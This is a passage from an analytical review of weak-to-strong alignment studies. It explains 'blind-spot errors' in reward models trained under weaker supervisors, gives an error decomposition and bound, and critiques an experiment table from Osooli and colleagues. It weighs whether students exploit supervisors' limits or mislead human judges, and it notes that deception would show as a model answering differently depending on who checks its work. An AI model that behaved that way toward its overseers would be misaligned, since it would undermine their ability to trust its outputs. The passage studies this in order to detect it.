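One of the researchers' examples fits this account. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the safer response suggests legal ways to get affordable energy. After training on trusted labels, the supervisor gave this response a probability of 0.43 and the ceiling gave it 0.99. The reference student barely ranked the pair correctly, giving the safer response 0.53, and this fell to 0.30 once helpfulness data were added. A single example can't settle the matter, but this one can be explained without assuming that the student was aware of the supervisor's limits.

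The researchers also found errors of this kind even when there was no conflict, by comparing the reference students with their ceilings. They acknowledge that these errors may come from wrong labels on pairs the supervisor doesn't understand, and that they can't fully separate this cause from deception.

"Blind-spot error" is a better name for what they measured. "Mislead" suits the experiment with human judges better, because people accepted more false answers. That doesn't show that the policy aimed to mislead them, though. Evidence of deception would have to show, for example, that a student answers differently depending on who will check its work.

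### Bias, variance and confident errors

In April 2026, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tried to find a statistical warning sign for blind-spot errors. They started from a standard decomposition of a reward estimate's mean squared error:

error = bias² + variance of the estimates + variance of the true rewards − 2 × covariance

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the average true reward, and covariance measures how much the estimates and true rewards rise and fall together. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 4 and 6. A model that scores them 5 and 7 has an error of 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A model that scores them 6 and 4 has no bias, but its error is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 because it reverses their order.

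The misfit between student and supervisor decomposes in the same way. The researchers combine the two in a bound:

√(student's error) ≤ √(supervisor's error) + √(misfit)

If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.09. Charikar and colleagues' earlier result would guarantee at most 0.03, since it subtracts the misfit from the supervisor's error. The new bound avoids their assumptions about the student, but it can never guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor.

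In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on harmlessness data from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Each dataset supplied 5,000 pairs for training the supervisor, 5,000 for it to label and 5,000 for testing. Each model was trained either to imitate preferred responses or by reinforcement learning (RL), which gives four combinations per dataset.

The blind-spot score is the share of the student's errors where the student gives the better response a probability below 0.25 and the supervisor gives it between 0.25 and 0.75. Yang and colleagues counted a supervisor that was confidently wrong as one that didn't know the answer. Osooli and colleagues leave such cases out of the blind-spot score but include them in a broader one. The last column shows the broader score minus the blind-spot score, which is the share of the student's errors where both models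 were confidently wrong.

| Dataset | Supervisor's training, student's training | Variance of student's confidence | Student confidently wrong, supervisor unsure | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation, imitation | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation, RL | 0.016 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL, imitation | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL, RL | 0.088 | 45.7% | 2.9% |
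| HH-RLHF | Imitation, imitation | 0.025 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation, RL | 0.041 | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| HH-RLHF | RL, imitation | 0.025 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RL, RL | 0.050 | 7.3% | 22.7% |

The variance of the student's confidence was the best predictor of the blind-spot score, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.83 for the error bound and 0.60 for the covariance between student and supervisor. Leaving out the most extreme setting lowered the correlation for variance only to 0.89. The researchers call these results exploratory because they cover just eight settings.

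The variance result may largely follow from how the measure is defined. A student whose probabilities stay near 0.5 can't make many confident errors, so students with more varied probabilities will almost inevitably score higher. If probabilities followed a bell curve around 0.5, about 4% of errors would be confident at a standard deviation of 0.12, and about 40% at 0.30. These figures are close to the combined totals for the least and most variable students in the table.

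The researchers say they estimate variance by repeating the weak labelling, so it differs from the spread of confidence across test pairs. But the square roots of their variances match the reported spreads to within 0.01 in all eight settings, if one of their tables lists the training combinations in reverse order.

The students had also hardly learned to rank the test pairs, making between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 pairs (44 to 53% accuracy). One reason may be that the researchers ranked responses by average log-probability, and neither imitation nor reinforcement learning directly trains a policy to order responses correctly by this measure. They also used the supervisor's confidence in the human-preferred response as a stand-in for the true reward, so their calculated bound doesn't limit the student's real error.

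The last two columns still show why the student with the most variable confidence had fewer blind-spot errors than another student on HH-RLHF. Its supervisor shared more of its confident mistakes. Training both models by RL produced the most shared confident errors on each dataset, but the combination of training methods with the most blind-spot errors differed between datasets. The researchers say their blind-spot score doesn't prove strategic intent.

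### Choosing pairs for trusted labels

Osooli and colleagues suggest prioritising pairs where the supervisor is unsure and the student is confident, though they don't test this. Suppose an expert can label 200 pairs, and a tenth of the data lies in the supervisor's blind spot. A random sample would include about 20 blind-spot pairs, so the student's measured accuracy on them would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. If all 200 pairs came from the blind spot, the standard error would be at most 3.5 points.

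But this selection would miss errors that the supervisor and student share, and so would correcting labels with the student's predictions. In the last setting in the table, these errors were three times as common as blind-spot errors. To catch shared errors, the expert would need to label some random pairs, including ones that look easy.

A few hundred trusted labels may be more useful for checking than for training, since Anthropic's unsupervised reward model did better than one trained on 512 human labels. The expert would have to repeat the check as the policy changes, because results on the policy's early responses may not predict results on later ones well.
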